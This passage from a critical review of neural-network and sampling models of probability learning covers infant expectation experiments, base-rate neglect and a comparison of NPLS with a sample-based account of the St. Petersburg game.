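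Infants might therefore manage with two rules of thumb instead of a detailed simulation of physics. However, the modellers decided when to use each network, and chose 75% for the distance network to match the number network. They also assume that infants have already learned both rules from everyday experience. Téglás and colleagues note that infants form expectations in situations new to them, which other researchers have taken as evidence that infants don't simply extrapolate from past frequencies. Under the two-network model, infants could transfer the rules to the new container, but the model doesn't explain how they recognise that the rules apply.

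The network's errors also differ much more than infants' looking times do. For a perfectly trained network, the squared error is 0.5625 for the unlikely ball, nine times the 0.0625 for the likely one. A repeat of Xu and Garcia's ping-pong experiment with a single ball, reported in *Expecting the Unexpected*, found that looking times for unlikely and likely draws differed by only about a third of a standard deviation. Predicting looking times from the network's errors would require a rule for converting errors into seconds, and a correlation doesn't test that rule.

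### Distributions with more than two values

The proof works separately for each input, so the same network can learn the chances of many possible events. Kharratzadeh and Shultz trained 50 networks on four events with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and others on a bell curve divided into small intervals. Both times the average outputs were close to the true values. The training examples recorded only whether each event had happened. A rainy day in August, for instance, counts as a 1 for rain and a 0 for sun and snow.

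After training on a grid of points from a two-dimensional bell curve, the networks also gave good estimates for points in between. A table of counts gives no estimate for a case that has never come up. But the amount of training data grows quickly as variables are added. With 21 values for each variable, four variables have 194,481 combinations and ten have nearly 17 trillion. Kharratzadeh and Shultz answer that a learner normally needs only a small part of these combinations.

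They also used the network to explain base-rate neglect, the tendency to take too little account of how common something is. Shrinking all the weights in a trained network makes its outputs more alike, so it gives common and rare causes almost equal probabilities. If a doctor's memory of how often two diseases occur faded in this way, the doctor would judge mainly by the symptoms. This is a possible mechanism, but they showed it only in simulations and did not fit it to people's judgements.

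### How NPLS relates to the model of the St. Petersburg game

Nobandegani and Shultz worked on both NPLS and sample-based expected utility (SbEU), and they cite their account of the St. Petersburg game as a precedent for using MCMC in NPLS. The two models have little in common except that in both, a person chooses by drawing at random from a set of possibilities.

| | NPLS | SbEU |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Examples of what happened | Known probabilities and payoffs |
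| What a person samples | A source, given the desired result | An outcome, given a gamble |
| Effect of larger payoffs | None | People imagine extreme outcomes more often |
| Main adjustable settings | Score threshold and β | Number of samples and utility curve |

Sampling also has different roles in SbEU and NPLS. In Vul and colleagues' argument, people sample because working out the probabilities would take too long. A trained NPLS network already outputs the probabilities, so sampling saves no effort and makes the choice worse. With outputs of 0.75 and 0.25, always choosing the better jar would yield a preferred lollipop 75% of the time, while choosing it three times out of four would yield one 62.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that children explore the options before exploiting what they know, which makes sense over many choices but not for an infant who chooses only once.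 The infant results therefore do not support SbEU's claim that sampling is the best use of limited time.

NPLS could learn the probabilities that SbEU takes as given. Suppose someone watched 20 plays of the St. Petersburg game. There is a 53% chance that none would pay more than $16. If none did, every example for a larger prize would have a target of 0, and the network's outputs for those prizes would fall towards zero unless it generalised from the smaller ones. SbEU would then have almost nothing to exaggerate, and the person would bid little. But the people in Hayden and Platt's survey read the rules without watching any plays, so they had no outcomes from which a network like NPLS could learn.
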